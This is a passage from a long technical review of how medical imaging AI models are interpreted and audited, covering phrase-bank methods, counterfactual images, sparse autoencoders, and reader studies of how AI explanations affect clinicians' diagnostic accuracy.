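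CLEAR's zero-shot accuracy was uneven. On 3,000 X-rays from Vietnam, it did better than CheXzero, the older foundation model, on pneumonia (AUROC 0.937 versus 0.889) and on nodules or masses (0.793 versus 0.662), but worse on enlarged hearts (0.782 versus 0.936). On X-rays from Indiana, its AUROC for nodules was only 0.586, so a high score for "nodule" there was weak evidence of a nodule.

The results also depend on the language model that supplies the phrase meanings, which has never processed an X-ray. When the developers changed this model but kept the images and phrases the same, the average AUROC on 200 validation images ranged from 0.607 to 0.789.

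The most useful audit examined the label "enlarged cardiomediastinum", a widening of the heart and the central part of the chest. A classifier trained for this label on top of CLEAR had an AUROC of 0.727, and most of its top phrases described atelectasis, which is often labeled in the same training images. The developers kept only the 49,167 phrases about the mediastinum and retrained the last layer. The AUROC rose to 0.784, and the top phrases described widened contours and an enlarged aorta.

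### What the reviewers doubted

In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer called CLEAR's interpretability "conceptual rather than actionable", and the developers ran the mediastinum experiment in response. Removing the atelectasis phrases improved the classifier, but CheXzero had reached 0.896 for the same finding in zero-shot prediction and fell to 0.728 only when trained on the same labels. Measured against that zero-shot score, the removal recovered about a third of the lost performance.

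The same reviewer pointed out that radiologists would still have to judge whether a phrase reflected a valid finding or an artifact, such as a position marker. The developers asked three radiologists to rate the top ten phrases for each of 13 labels. On average, the radiologists classified 89.8% of the phrases as relevant to the diagnosis, 10.2% as real but unspecific, and none as artifacts.

The absence of artifacts from the highly ranked phrases is weak evidence that the model ignores them. The phrases came from reports, and radiologists seldom describe position markers or scanner noise, so there were few such phrases to rank. The ratings were more informative about the mediastinum, where the radiologists judged 80% of the phrases unspecific, which independently supported the audit's findings.

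The reviewer also worried that the language model might have invented phrases. Three radiologists checked 50 extracted phrases against the original reports and found that none were invented. With so small a sample, the true rate of invented phrases could still be as high as about 6%, or 22,000 phrases in the full bank.

The reviewer's most important objection was to the claim that every prediction was "traceable to specific radiological observations". The reviewer argued that the phrases correlate with the model's internal features, but nothing verifies that they match real findings in the image. The developers agreed and now write that predictions are "decomposable into weighted contributions" from observations, and that the link between images and phrases is correlational.

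CLEAR's developers also built a concept bottleneck model, and more than half of the additional phrases they list for it describe change, such as atelectasis that "has worsened" or effusions that "improved". A single X-ray can't show change, so a high score for such a phrase must reflect something else, perhaps the severity of the disease or the look of X-rays from patients who are imaged every day. Another phrase describes a pneumothorax that has shrunk "with chest tube in place", and an X-ray could match it because of the tube alone.

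### Medical terminologies and named units

Developers can also start from an existing terminology. *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training* (Nie, He and colleagues, 2025) presents ConceptCLIP, a model that covers many kinds of imaging. It was trained on 23 million medical images with captions and terms from the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of biomedical vocabularies. SmartX Lab's *ConceptCLIP article published in Nature Biomedical Engineering* (2026) describes the aim as explanations that clinicians can "understand, verify, and challenge". A standard terminology avoids odd concepts such as "has worsened", but it is no more likely than a report to contain a term for one scanner's noise pattern.

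*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) names each unit in a trained mammography network with the phrase whose similarity scores across a set of images best match the unit's activity. Networks trained on mammograms had more units with clinically relevant names than networks trained on other images. Further training on a specific task strengthened some groups of concepts, such as benign calcifications, and weakened others, such as breast density. However, some phrase will always match best, even if the unit responds to something none of the phrases describe.

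### Auditing 221 diagnoses

The largest test of a report-based vocabulary is the August 2026 audit by Wu and colleagues, which matched CT classifiers for 221 conditions to phrases from radiology reports. Their method, Auditable CT Phenotyping (ACT), applies CLEAR's pipeline to three-dimensional scans. They trained it on chest and abdominal scans from 38,317 patients, then applied it to CT pulmonary angiography, a type of scan it had not been trained on and that doctors use mainly to look for blood clots in the lungs.

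Wu and colleagues trained the classifiers 20 times from different starting points, averaged the phrase rankings, and tested the classifiers on 2,612 scans. The average AUROC was 0.709, compared with 0.662 for classifiers built on an older CT model.

The bank contains fewer concepts than phrases because it keeps near-duplicates and negated statements. The researchers found exact matches in RadLex, a standard list of radiology terms, for 20,307 of the 376,194 phrases, and these covered only 361 findings. Looser matching would identify more findings, but not hundreds of thousands.

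The phrase about calcium in the aorta and coronary arteries ranked first for 20 conditions, and a phrase about widened bile ducts ranked first for 15, including dependence on a ventilator and difficulty emptying the bladder. Osteoporosis and major depressive disorder shared 14 of their top 25 phrases. The leading phrases for high blood sodium, which has no visible sign on a scan, described lung disease, and the AUROC was still 0.81. The leading phrases for metastatic cancer described drains, stents and earlier surgery, which are signs of treatment.

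Other results made medical sense. For pneumonia, bronchiectasis (widened airways) and coronary artery disease, the top ten phrases all described the disease or something closely related to it.

A short clinical list would have missed the odd results. A concept set for osteoporosis would probably include low bone density and collapsed vertebrae, but not calcified arteries, which are a sign of aging. An audit with that set would rank the bone findings but not show that the classifier was more closely aligned with arterial calcium. The broad bank revealed this without anyone having to suspect calcium beforehand.

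The ranking doesn't prove that a classifier relied on calcium, and Wu and colleagues call such phrases only "candidate proxy directions". The ranking also doesn't account for how well a phrase fits a particular scan, and the top phrase stands for a group of similar ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that the recurring themes reflect age-related disease of the arteries, acute lung illness and earlier treatment. The bile duct phrase is harder to explain for a bladder problem and may partly reflect how the language model arranges phrases. Comparing patients of the same age with and without calcified arteries would be a sensible next step.

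### Restricting the phrases

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the classifiers could work without the questionable phrases. Clinicians wrote keyword rules for which phrases count as evidence for each condition, excluding drains, catheters, stents and other devices. For 54 conditions, the bank contained at least one phrase naming defining evidence. For another 32, it contained only associated findings. For the remaining 135, a majority of the conditions, no phrase passed the rules despite the bank's size.

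For the 86 conditions with suitable phrases, the researchers recomputed h(x) using only those phrases (a median of 1,744 per condition) and trained new classifiers. AUROC rose by 0.01 on average, increasing for 55 conditions and decreasing for 31.

| Condition | Phrases kept | AUROC, full bank | AUROC, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary tract infection | 26 | 0.695 | 0.718 |
| Acute pulmonary embolism | 56 | 0.564 | 0.571 |
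| Deep vein thrombosis | 90 | 0.659 | 0.675 |
| Osteoporosis | 477 | 0.758 | 0.809 |
| Metastatic cancer | 2,479 | 0.779 | 0.811 |
| Congestive heart failure | 3,466 | 0.794 | 0.790 |
| Lung cancer | 10,972 | 0.839 | 0.821 |

The researchers did not test these differences for significance. They also trained the full-bank classifiers for all 221 conditions together and the restricted ones separately, which may explain some of the gain. It is safer to conclude that, on average, restriction reduced accuracy little or not at all.

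It is less clear whether the restricted classifiers use the evidence their phrases describe. A scan of the lung arteries doesn't show the bladder or the leg veins, where most deep vein thromboses form. Yet the classifiers for conditions in these areas did as well with a few dozen approved phrases as with the full bank. Their similarity scores probably reflect signs in the chest of something that accompanies the condition, such as age or general ill health.

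The row for acute pulmonary embolism supports the same conclusion. The classifier did only slightly better than chance on this disease, which the scans are meant to find, but reached 0.82 for ventilator dependence. ACT seems to detect severe illness more easily than a clot. In chest scans with outlined findings, its score for consolidation rose with the volume of the diseased area (correlation 0.58). For lung nodules the correlation was only 0.17, and in one collection the nodule score detected them no better than chance.

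### Information that phrases don't remove

A classifier that uses a bank of phrases can also draw on features the phrases don't describe. Suppose an image network produces two numbers, one for fluid in the chest and one for the scanner's noise pattern. The phrase "pleural effusion" has the vector (1, 0). The phrase "low lung volumes" has the vector (0.8, 0.6), because the hospital's portable scanner mostly images patients in bed, who can't breathe in deeply.

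Two patients have the same amount of fluid but were imaged on different scanners, so their image vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Both vectors have a similarity of 0.6 to "pleural effusion", but their similarities to "low lung volumes" are 0.96 and 0. A classifier can recover the scanner exactly by taking the second similarity, subtracting 0.8 times the first, and dividing by 0.6. An explanation would then show that low lung volumes raised the score and effusion lowered it, without any reference to the scanner.

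The same can happen in the real models. Wu and colleagues note that ACT produces its phrase-based description of a scan by applying a fixed linear transformation to 768 numbers and then scaling the result. The similarities to the phrases are all computed from those 768 numbers, however many phrases the bank contains. If the phrases are varied enough, a classifier can reconstruct any weighted sum of the numbers from the similarities, including one that identifies the scanner. As with leakage in a concept bottleneck model, the classifier can then use non-medical information even though its inputs have medical names.

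Removing phrases doesn't necessarily keep unwanted information from the classifier. CLEAR's 49,167 phrases about the mediastinum far outnumber the 768 values they are compared with, as do the median 1,744 phrases in ACT. The phrases may be too alike to preserve all the information in those values, but the method doesn't guarantee that the unwanted part is lost. Restricting the phrases can still change a classifier, as it did in CLEAR, because it makes some patterns stronger in h(x) and therefore easier to learn. With only 26 phrases, most of the information in the 768 values must be lost, but the remaining similarities can still track age or illness.

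A probe on the restricted h(x) would show whether it still encodes the scanner, the hospital or the patient's age. Changing the image would show whether the classifier uses that information. The phrase ranking can't replace either test because it always puts some phrase first.

Typing in the missing concept helps only if the model has learned what it looks like. Reports often mention chest tubes, so a model trained on them can probably score images for that phrase. They rarely mention the scanner's manufacturer, so the model has little basis for linking the name to a noise pattern. Nobody has described some signals, such as the one that reveals race in chest X-rays, so there is no phrase to type, and the search has to start from the model's internal features or from the images.

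## Finding features nobody has named

Some methods find features without starting from a list of phrases. Researchers can alter an image until a classifier's output changes, then ask physicians what is different. They can also split a model's internal values into thousands of features and look for names afterward. Either way, a person or a program still has to put the result into words.

### Altering an image until the answer changes

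A counterfactual image is a generated variant of a real image, altered just enough to change the model's output. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used such images in 2023 to audit five skin cancer classifiers. They trained a generator, a network that takes a photograph x and a target score c and returns a new photograph G(x, c). The classifier itself stays fixed. Training the generator minimizes

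L_real + L_target + 3·L_return

L_real is high if a second network can tell the new picture from real photographs. L_target is high if the classifier's score for the new picture is far from the target. L_return is high if the generator can't restore the original picture from the new one and the original score. L_return discourages unnecessary changes.

For each mole, the researchers generated one version that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. If the generator adds a tint or blur to every picture, both versions will have it, so comparing them with each other rather than with the original helps avoid mistaking it for something the classifier uses.

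A generated picture can also contain changes that the classifier ignores. In an earlier version of the technique, the second network compared each new picture with real ones that had received a similar score. If photographs with low scores rarely contained rulers, the generator could learn to erase rulers just to make its pictures resemble those photographs. DeGrave and colleagues removed that incentive by comparing the new pictures with real photographs regardless of score.

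They also lowered the weight on L_return from 100, the value suggested for the original technique, to 3 so that people could see the differences, because physicians can't describe what they can't see. But the lower weight steers the search toward visible changes, and a classifier may also respond to fainter ones.

### Five skin cancer classifiers

Two of the classifiers came from smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. DeepDerm reproduced a well-known academic classifier, and ModelDerm 2018 was an early version of a classifier later approved for use in Europe. The fifth imitated the winner of a 2020 competition. For each classifier, the researchers trained one generator on dermatoscope images and another on ordinary photographs. Each of the ten generators took between a week and a month to train.

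Two dermatologists then compared the benign and malignant versions of 192 images for each classifier, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they chose the version that looked more like melanoma and recorded what differed, at first entirely in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a menu for later pairs, but the dermatologists could still add new ones. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 pairs would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

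Darker pigment in the mole was the most common difference for every classifier. It usually raised the malignancy score, as a dermatologist would expect, except with ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, which it had never been trained on. Three classifiers also responded to atypical pigment networks, one of the items on the seven-point checklist. Other differences lay outside the mole or affected the whole image.

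| Difference | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Pinker image | Toward benign for DeepDerm, toward malignant for Scanoma |
| More visible skin grooves | Toward benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm |
| More hair | Usually toward benign in dermatoscope images, sometimes toward malignant in ordinary photographs |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Toward benign or malignant, depending on the classifier |
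| Darker surrounding skin | Toward malignant in ordinary photographs |

None of these features appears in the seven-point checklist, so a concept set drawn from it would have missed them all. But they are easy to describe once someone has seen the pairs. Some may carry medical information. Skin grooves, for example, can be clues to the patient's age, sun exposure or the mole's location. DeGrave and colleagues consider the reliance on color balance almost certainly undesirable.

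Shifting the colors of 20,260 dermatoscope images and rerunning the classifiers moved the scores in the directions that the counterfactual images had suggested. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 for DeepDerm, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is direct evidence that the classifiers use color balance. The evidence for skin texture is weaker, because no reliable tool could change the grooves without changing anything else.

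The pairs also don't explain how a classifier came to rely on a feature. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the audit's senior authors, suggests that a training set may have contained many melanomas on hairy skin, which would make hair a sign of malignancy. But in the dermatoscope images, hair mostly made lesions look more benign to the classifiers, which would require a training set with many benign lesions on hairy skin. Darker surrounding skin is ambiguous because it could represent skin tone, poor lighting or a camera setting. The classifier most sensitive to it had been trained only on images of light skin.

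DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that human biases may have obscured patterns peculiar to AI. The dermatologists could record only what they noticed, and even a subtle change can greatly affect a classifier's score. They also discarded pictures with visible artifacts, which was sensible quality control, but a strange pattern that a classifier used might have looked like an artifact.

### Eyeliner, eyelids and collarbones

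Google researchers have applied a related method, StylEx, to photographs of the outer eye, images of the retina and chest X-rays. StylEx changes one attribute of an image at a time and keeps the attributes that affect the classifier most (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024, *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*). A panel that included clinicians and social scientists then interpreted these attributes.

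The researchers first checked that StylEx could recover known signs. It produced the spoke-like opacities of cataracts, wider retinal veins for smokers and an enlarged left ventricle for abnormal chest X-rays. For a model that predicts hemoglobin from eye photographs, it also produced thicker eyeliner, which lowered the predicted level. Women wear more makeup and have lower hemoglobin on average, so the model was probably using eyeliner as a sign of sex.

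For a model that predicts race from chest X-rays, one attribute was the position of the collarbones, which look lower or higher depending on whether the patient stands or lies in a hospital bed. The researchers checked the records and found that the racial mix differed between standing and lying X-rays in the direction the collarbones suggested. This is further evidence that part of the race signal comes from how staff take the X-ray.

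Lang and Cole-Lewis warn that StylEx doesn't establish causes, and that associations may reflect unmeasured variables, such as access to care. The eyeliner pictures show that eyeliner affects the model's output, but not why it is associated with low hemoglobin in the data. The panel could guess the reason because it is well known that women wear eyeliner more often than men, but a less familiar confounder could easily be mistaken for a new sign of disease.

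### Splitting the model's internal values

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the internal values h(x) instead of the image. It rewrites them as a longer list of features, few of them active at once. The hope is that each feature will then stand for one thing, whereas a single entry of h(x) usually mixes several. Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *MEDCONCEPT*, use the basic form. An encoder computes the features z, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

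z = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, and λ sets how much it adds. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest feature values. Both approaches work without labels or words.

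Suppose h is (0.8, 0.4) for an X-ray, and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), which represent fluid, a chest tube and a pacemaker. The SAE can rebuild h exactly from 0.5 of fluid and 0.5 of tube, or from 0.8 of fluid and 0.4 of pacemaker. The feature values add up to 1.0 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, so the penalty favors fluid and a tube. If the patient has a pacemaker and no tube, that choice is wrong even though it reconstructs h exactly.

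In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the internal values that two foundation models, the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3, produced for 909,873 CT and MRI slices. The SAEs reproduced up to 94.1% of the variation in BiomedParse's values (R² = 0.941). Simple classifiers using only ten SAE features reached 87.8% of the AUROC they achieved with all of BiomedParse's original values.

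The 87.8% figure overstates how much performance the ten features kept, because guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5, would already score 55% of the original 0.907. The ten features reached about 0.80, which is about 73% of the original performance above chance. The tasks were also about anatomy, in a collection without diseased cases, so the result doesn't show that ten features are enough for a diagnosis.

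A high R² doesn't show that the features mean anything. Wesp and colleagues also trained SAEs on a version of BiomedParse with random weights, and R² reached 0.915, but classifiers built on those features had an AUROC of at most 0.651.

An SAE has no feature for whatever it fails to rebuild, so that information can't be named. In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues present PICASSO, an SAE trained on more than 120 million patches of tissue from 32 cancer types. With 30 features active per patch, it explained just over 80% of the variation in the foundation model's values. Several diagnostic models made nearly the same predictions when given the rebuilt values, so they made little use of what PICASSO missed, though another model might depend on it more.

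### Who supplies the name

An SAE's features are numbered, not named. In pathology, specialists can name them by looking at the patches that activate each feature most. PICASSO also has an image generator that shows the same tissue with one feature turned up in steps. As the "lymphocyte" feature is turned up, the generated patch fills with lymphocytes, a type of immune cell. This helps when the top patches have so much in common that it is hard to tell which shared trait the feature represents.

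Two pathologists reviewed panels of example images from *Histoscope*, a 2026 tool for inspecting a model's features, and judged that 82% of the panels showed a single concept. The software had classified 38 features as mixed because they were active in several diagnostic classes, but the pathologists thought 32 of these showed a single concept. An automatic score tied to diagnoses can therefore reject a feature that pathologists recognize.

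Many projects leave the naming to software because specialists can't review tens of thousands of features. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, a model that writes draft reports for chest X-rays. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on MAIRA-2's internal values. For each feature, a language model compared examples that activated it with examples that didn't, and wrote a description. A language model then used the description to predict whether the feature would be active on new examples.

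Nearly every feature (99.5%) got a description, but only 288 descriptions, covering 1.8% of all features, scored above 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Another 46% scored below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. One of the best descriptions, at 0.96, was for placing or removing chest tubes. Many of the worst were generic, such as a comparison of current and earlier images.

A poor score can mean that a feature has no single meaning, or that the language model missed it. The second possibility is a serious concern here because the language model received only text, not the X-rays. It could identify a feature for chest tubes from the reports, but it had almost no chance of identifying one for scanner noise, which would probably have ended up among the 46%.

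Wesp and colleagues gave the naming model the images, together with information such as the body region and the patient's age. It named only the 100 most coherent features from each foundation model. In a second run, the same naming model tried to pick the right description of each feature from five options. It succeeded for 70 features from BiomedParse and 83 from DINOv3, compared with the 20 expected from guessing. No radiologist checked the names, and because the same model wrote and tested them, a name could pass the test even if a radiologist would reject it.

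### Checking names against reports

Haque and colleagues name each feature of their SAE for abdominal CT with the most similar term from a vocabulary built from a medical terminology and expanded by a language model. Every feature therefore gets a name, whether or not it fits. A medical language model then compares the names of a scan's active features with the radiologist's report. It labels a name Aligned if the report supports it, Unaligned if the report contradicts or doesn't support it, and Uncertain if the report is too ambiguous to tell.

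In one collection, 30% to 35% of the typical scan's 25 most active names were Aligned. In another, fewer than 10% were Aligned and more than 80% were Unaligned. Haque and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how much the reports in each collection contain. They acknowledge that a finding visible on the scan but missing from the report counts as Unaligned.

The check favors features that radiologists write about, and it can't identify the others. Suppose a feature responds to the noise of a scanner that a hospital uses for emergency patients, and the closest term is "free fluid". The name will count as Aligned in patients who have free fluid and as Unaligned in the rest, where it will look like an ordinary naming error. Neither result shows that the feature responds to scanner noise. A large share of Unaligned names could therefore come from bad naming, short reports or real features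 that reports leave out, and someone has to check the images to tell which.

### Testing a name by intervention

A name that predicts when a feature is active may not describe how the feature affects the output. Bouzid and colleagues tested this on features with good descriptions by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to MAIRA-2's internal values and comparing the new report with the old one. Even for the best of these features, only 11.3% of the reports changed as intended with no other changes. Across all the features, about 35% of the reports didn't change at all. In one report, turning up a feature described as "immediate notification of findings by telephone" added a collapsed lung and a second effusion but no mention of a telephone.

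When a feature's name fails a steering test, the name may be wrong, or the added direction may have pushed the model's internal values into a range it never normally produces. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Even so, a name that fails it is a poor basis for explaining a report to a radiologist.

Removing features gave clearer results in prostate cancer. Pathologists assign each tumor region a Gleason pattern from 3 to 5, based on how much its glands have lost their normal structure. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) trained an SAE with 2,048 features on biopsies, then trained it further on outlines drawn by pathologists. This tied 69 features to six growth patterns, such as cribriform glands, but the network that assigns the Gleason pattern uses all 2,048.

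The researchers set the named features for each Gleason pattern to zero and counted how many small regions the network still assigned to that pattern. For comparison, they also zeroed 20 random sets of unnamed features, each the same size as the named set and active about as often. The table shows the results for 100 slides.

| Gleason pattern | Named features removed | Change in regions assigned | Change with random sets |
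|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The network clearly depends on the named features, but the comparison may exaggerate how much. The 69 features account for about 42% of the total activity in tumor tissue. The random sets matched them in how often they were active, but not necessarily in how strongly, so removing a named set may delete more of the input than removing a random one.

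Nearly half of the pattern 4 regions survived the removal of the named features, so much of the evidence for pattern 4 lies in the 1,979 features without names. Zafeiriou and colleagues point out that pattern 4 is broad and that one of its gland types had no named set. The unnamed features could represent such glands, but removal alone can't rule out that they represent something unrelated to the tumor.

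A large effect from removing features also doesn't confirm that they were named correctly. Removing the five features named for comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside tumor glands) eliminated 65% of the pattern 5 regions. But only one of the five was linked more closely to comedonecrosis than to any other growth pattern, and most of them were also in the set named for cords of tumor cells. The network may have relied on the cords much more than on the dead tissue.

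### Removing a feature without naming it

A developer who knows the source of an unwanted signal may not need a description of it. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) used images of the same prostate tissue from two scanners. They trained a classifier on an SAE's 3,840 features to tell the scanners apart, ranked the features by their weights and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. They then trained a model on the remaining features to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

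The gains were small. On tissue prepared or scanned in four unfamiliar ways, the average AUROC was 0.614 with the foundation model's original values, 0.609 with all the SAE features and 0.622 after the researchers removed 3,500 of those features. The original values still worked best on thinner tissue sections. The researchers had to remove more than 90% of the features to get the best average, which suggests that the scanner signal was spread across many features.

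Like balancing the training data, this approach works only if the source of the signal is recorded. PICASSO instead relies on pathologists to identify features for artifacts such as folded tissue and then switch them off. Neither approach helps with a signal that has no label in the records and means nothing to the people looking at it.

### Whether people need new words

Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words for such signals and argue that a good new word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to convey something precise. They demonstrated the idea on language models, including with a new word that controls the length of their answers. This shows that a new word can help people control a model, but they didn't test whether a radiologist could learn to recognize an unfamiliar pattern in an X-ray.

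In the audits, ordinary words were often enough to describe the features found. "Skin grooves", "eyeliner" and "pinker" are not new terms, but there had been no reason to look for what they describe. This evidence is one-sided, though, because the dermatology audit included only features that a dermatologist could describe. It could hardly have found one that needed a new word.

A more practical difficulty is that a name needs a stable feature to refer to. Zafeiriou and colleagues cite work showing that SAEs trained twice on the same data, from different random starting points, can learn different features. A word coined for feature 730 of one SAE may match nothing in the next. Their own maps of five growth patterns were almost equally accurate across seven training runs, but pathologists' outlines had tied those features to known structures, and no such outlines exist for an unnamed signal.

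Naming the signal that lets AI models predict a patient's race from X-rays could help researchers record it and compare hospitals, but radiologists still couldn't look for it themselves, because a name wouldn't make it visible.

### Candidate signs for clinicians

The search for unnamed features has produced at least two possible signs of disease that clinicians could learn to look for. One, found with StylEx, is paler eyelid margins, which raised a model's estimate of HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. Lang and Cole-Lewis note that this fits earlier research linking diabetes to disease of the oil glands in the eyelids, and they recommend further study.

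The other came from PICASSO. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues report that hobnailing, in which cells bulge from a surface like the heads of nails, is a previously unrecognized marker of EGFR mutations in a common type of lung cancer. Doctors use these mutations to help choose a drug. Pathologists could already see and name the pattern, so what they may learn from the model is its link to the mutations.

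Researchers can test either sign without the model. Pathologists could score hobnailing on slides from new hospitals without knowing which tumors have the mutation, and researchers could then check whether the scores predict the mutation. This would also help rule out a confounder like the eyeliner. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) automate the step from a slide classifier to a described tissue feature, so researchers may soon generate candidates faster than pathologists can test them.

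## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

A clinician with a patient waiting sees an image, the model's output and perhaps an explanation, and must decide whether to follow the model. They don't have time to train an autoencoder or spend a day comparing altered images. Researchers study these decisions in reader studies, where people diagnose cases with different kinds of help. These studies usually measure accuracy, trust and deference, which is the tendency to follow a model whether or not it is right, but rarely whether participants noticed that the model relied on the wrong feature.

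### Skin diagnoses by lay people and physicians

One of the largest reader studies of explanations appeared in *Nature Medicine* on August 4, 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a 2025 preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues, describes the study's two experiments. In one, 623 lay people judged whether moles were melanomas. In the other, 153 primary care physicians gave their top three diagnoses for photographs of skin diseases.

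Each person viewed 12 images. The researchers randomly assigned people to see either the AI's prediction and confidence alone, or the prediction with one of three additions: a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. Some people made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, and others saw the answer from the start.

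For each lay person, the AI was right about 10 of the 12 moles. Its help raised their average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each type of help.

| What lay people saw | All moles | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

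The written explanation did better overall because the AI was usually right. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right only half the time, their accuracy would fall by about 3 points with the prediction alone and about 4 points with the written explanation. A model could become that unreliable at a new hospital if it relied on a shortcut that doesn't work there.

A separate network made the predictions, and GPT-4V wrote reasons for them. GPT-4V rarely invented findings, but it often cited criteria that were only partly present or hard to see. When the network misclassified one harmless mole as a melanoma, GPT-4V gave as the reason that its two halves had different shapes. As with MedCBR, the text couldn't show what had influenced the network.

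The physicians had a much harder task, and without AI their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the written explanation. This 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 20.7 points worse with the written explanation to 4.4 points better. Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, but this is true only of the averages. Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with the written explanation (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08).

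Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors, since wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because their accuracy was already low without the AI. They saw roughly 380 cases with a wrong prediction, and at their usual rate they would have diagnosed only about 44 of those correctly on their own. Replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have changed their accuracy.

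The study's measure of deference has a similar weakness. It classifies people as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would still get two such cases wrong 78% of the time. The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This supports the idea that experience protects people from deferring to the AI, but it doesn't fix the problem with the measure.

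The published abstract, on Stanford University's *All Publications* page, gives the same numbers of participants and the same contrast between lay people and physicians, but it is more cautious about timing. The preprint's abstract says that seeing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong. The published one says only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to stay too close to the first answer seen. The cautious wording fits the preprint's results better, because the order made no significant difference to final accuracy. Among physicians who saw written explanations, however, the deferential share was 19 points higher when the AI's answer came first.

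### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

In an April 2026 experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues found that a longer explanation helped. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases, which included a short history and at least one CT or MRI image per case.

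The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 points higher than without AI and 7.2 points higher than with the single diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The true benefit over the single diagnosis could therefore be large or close to zero.

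Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its correct diagnoses from 15 to 16 of 20. Radiologists who copied its answers would have gained 5 percentage points from that alone. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained significant when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct, but it shrank to 2.5 points when they adjusted for decision time and text length. They found no significant benefit in the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally correct or incorrect in every format, though analyzing only these cases also made a real effect harder to detect.

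When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with a single diagnosis. When GPT-4 listed five diagnoses, they accepted its wrong first choice in 80.0% of such cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures don't show this when the comparison is with a single diagnosis. In that comparison, the reasoning seems to have made radiologists more willing to accept correct advice but no better at rejecting wrong advice.

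This result doesn't contradict the skin study. The radiologists were working in their own specialty, and the written history sometimes stated the main scan findings, so they could check the reasoning against it. The primary care physicians had only a photograph. Both estimates are also imprecise, and neither experiment included a planted shortcut to test whether readers would find it.

### A model biased on purpose

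An earlier American trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), addressed that question more directly. It enrolled 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, then three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

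| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The table shows changes in percentage points from an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. Each clinician made nine assessments with the biased model (three diagnoses for each of three patients), so a loss of 11.3 points is about one additional mistake per clinician. Heatmaps reduced the loss by 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but the heatmaps didn't undo most of the loss.

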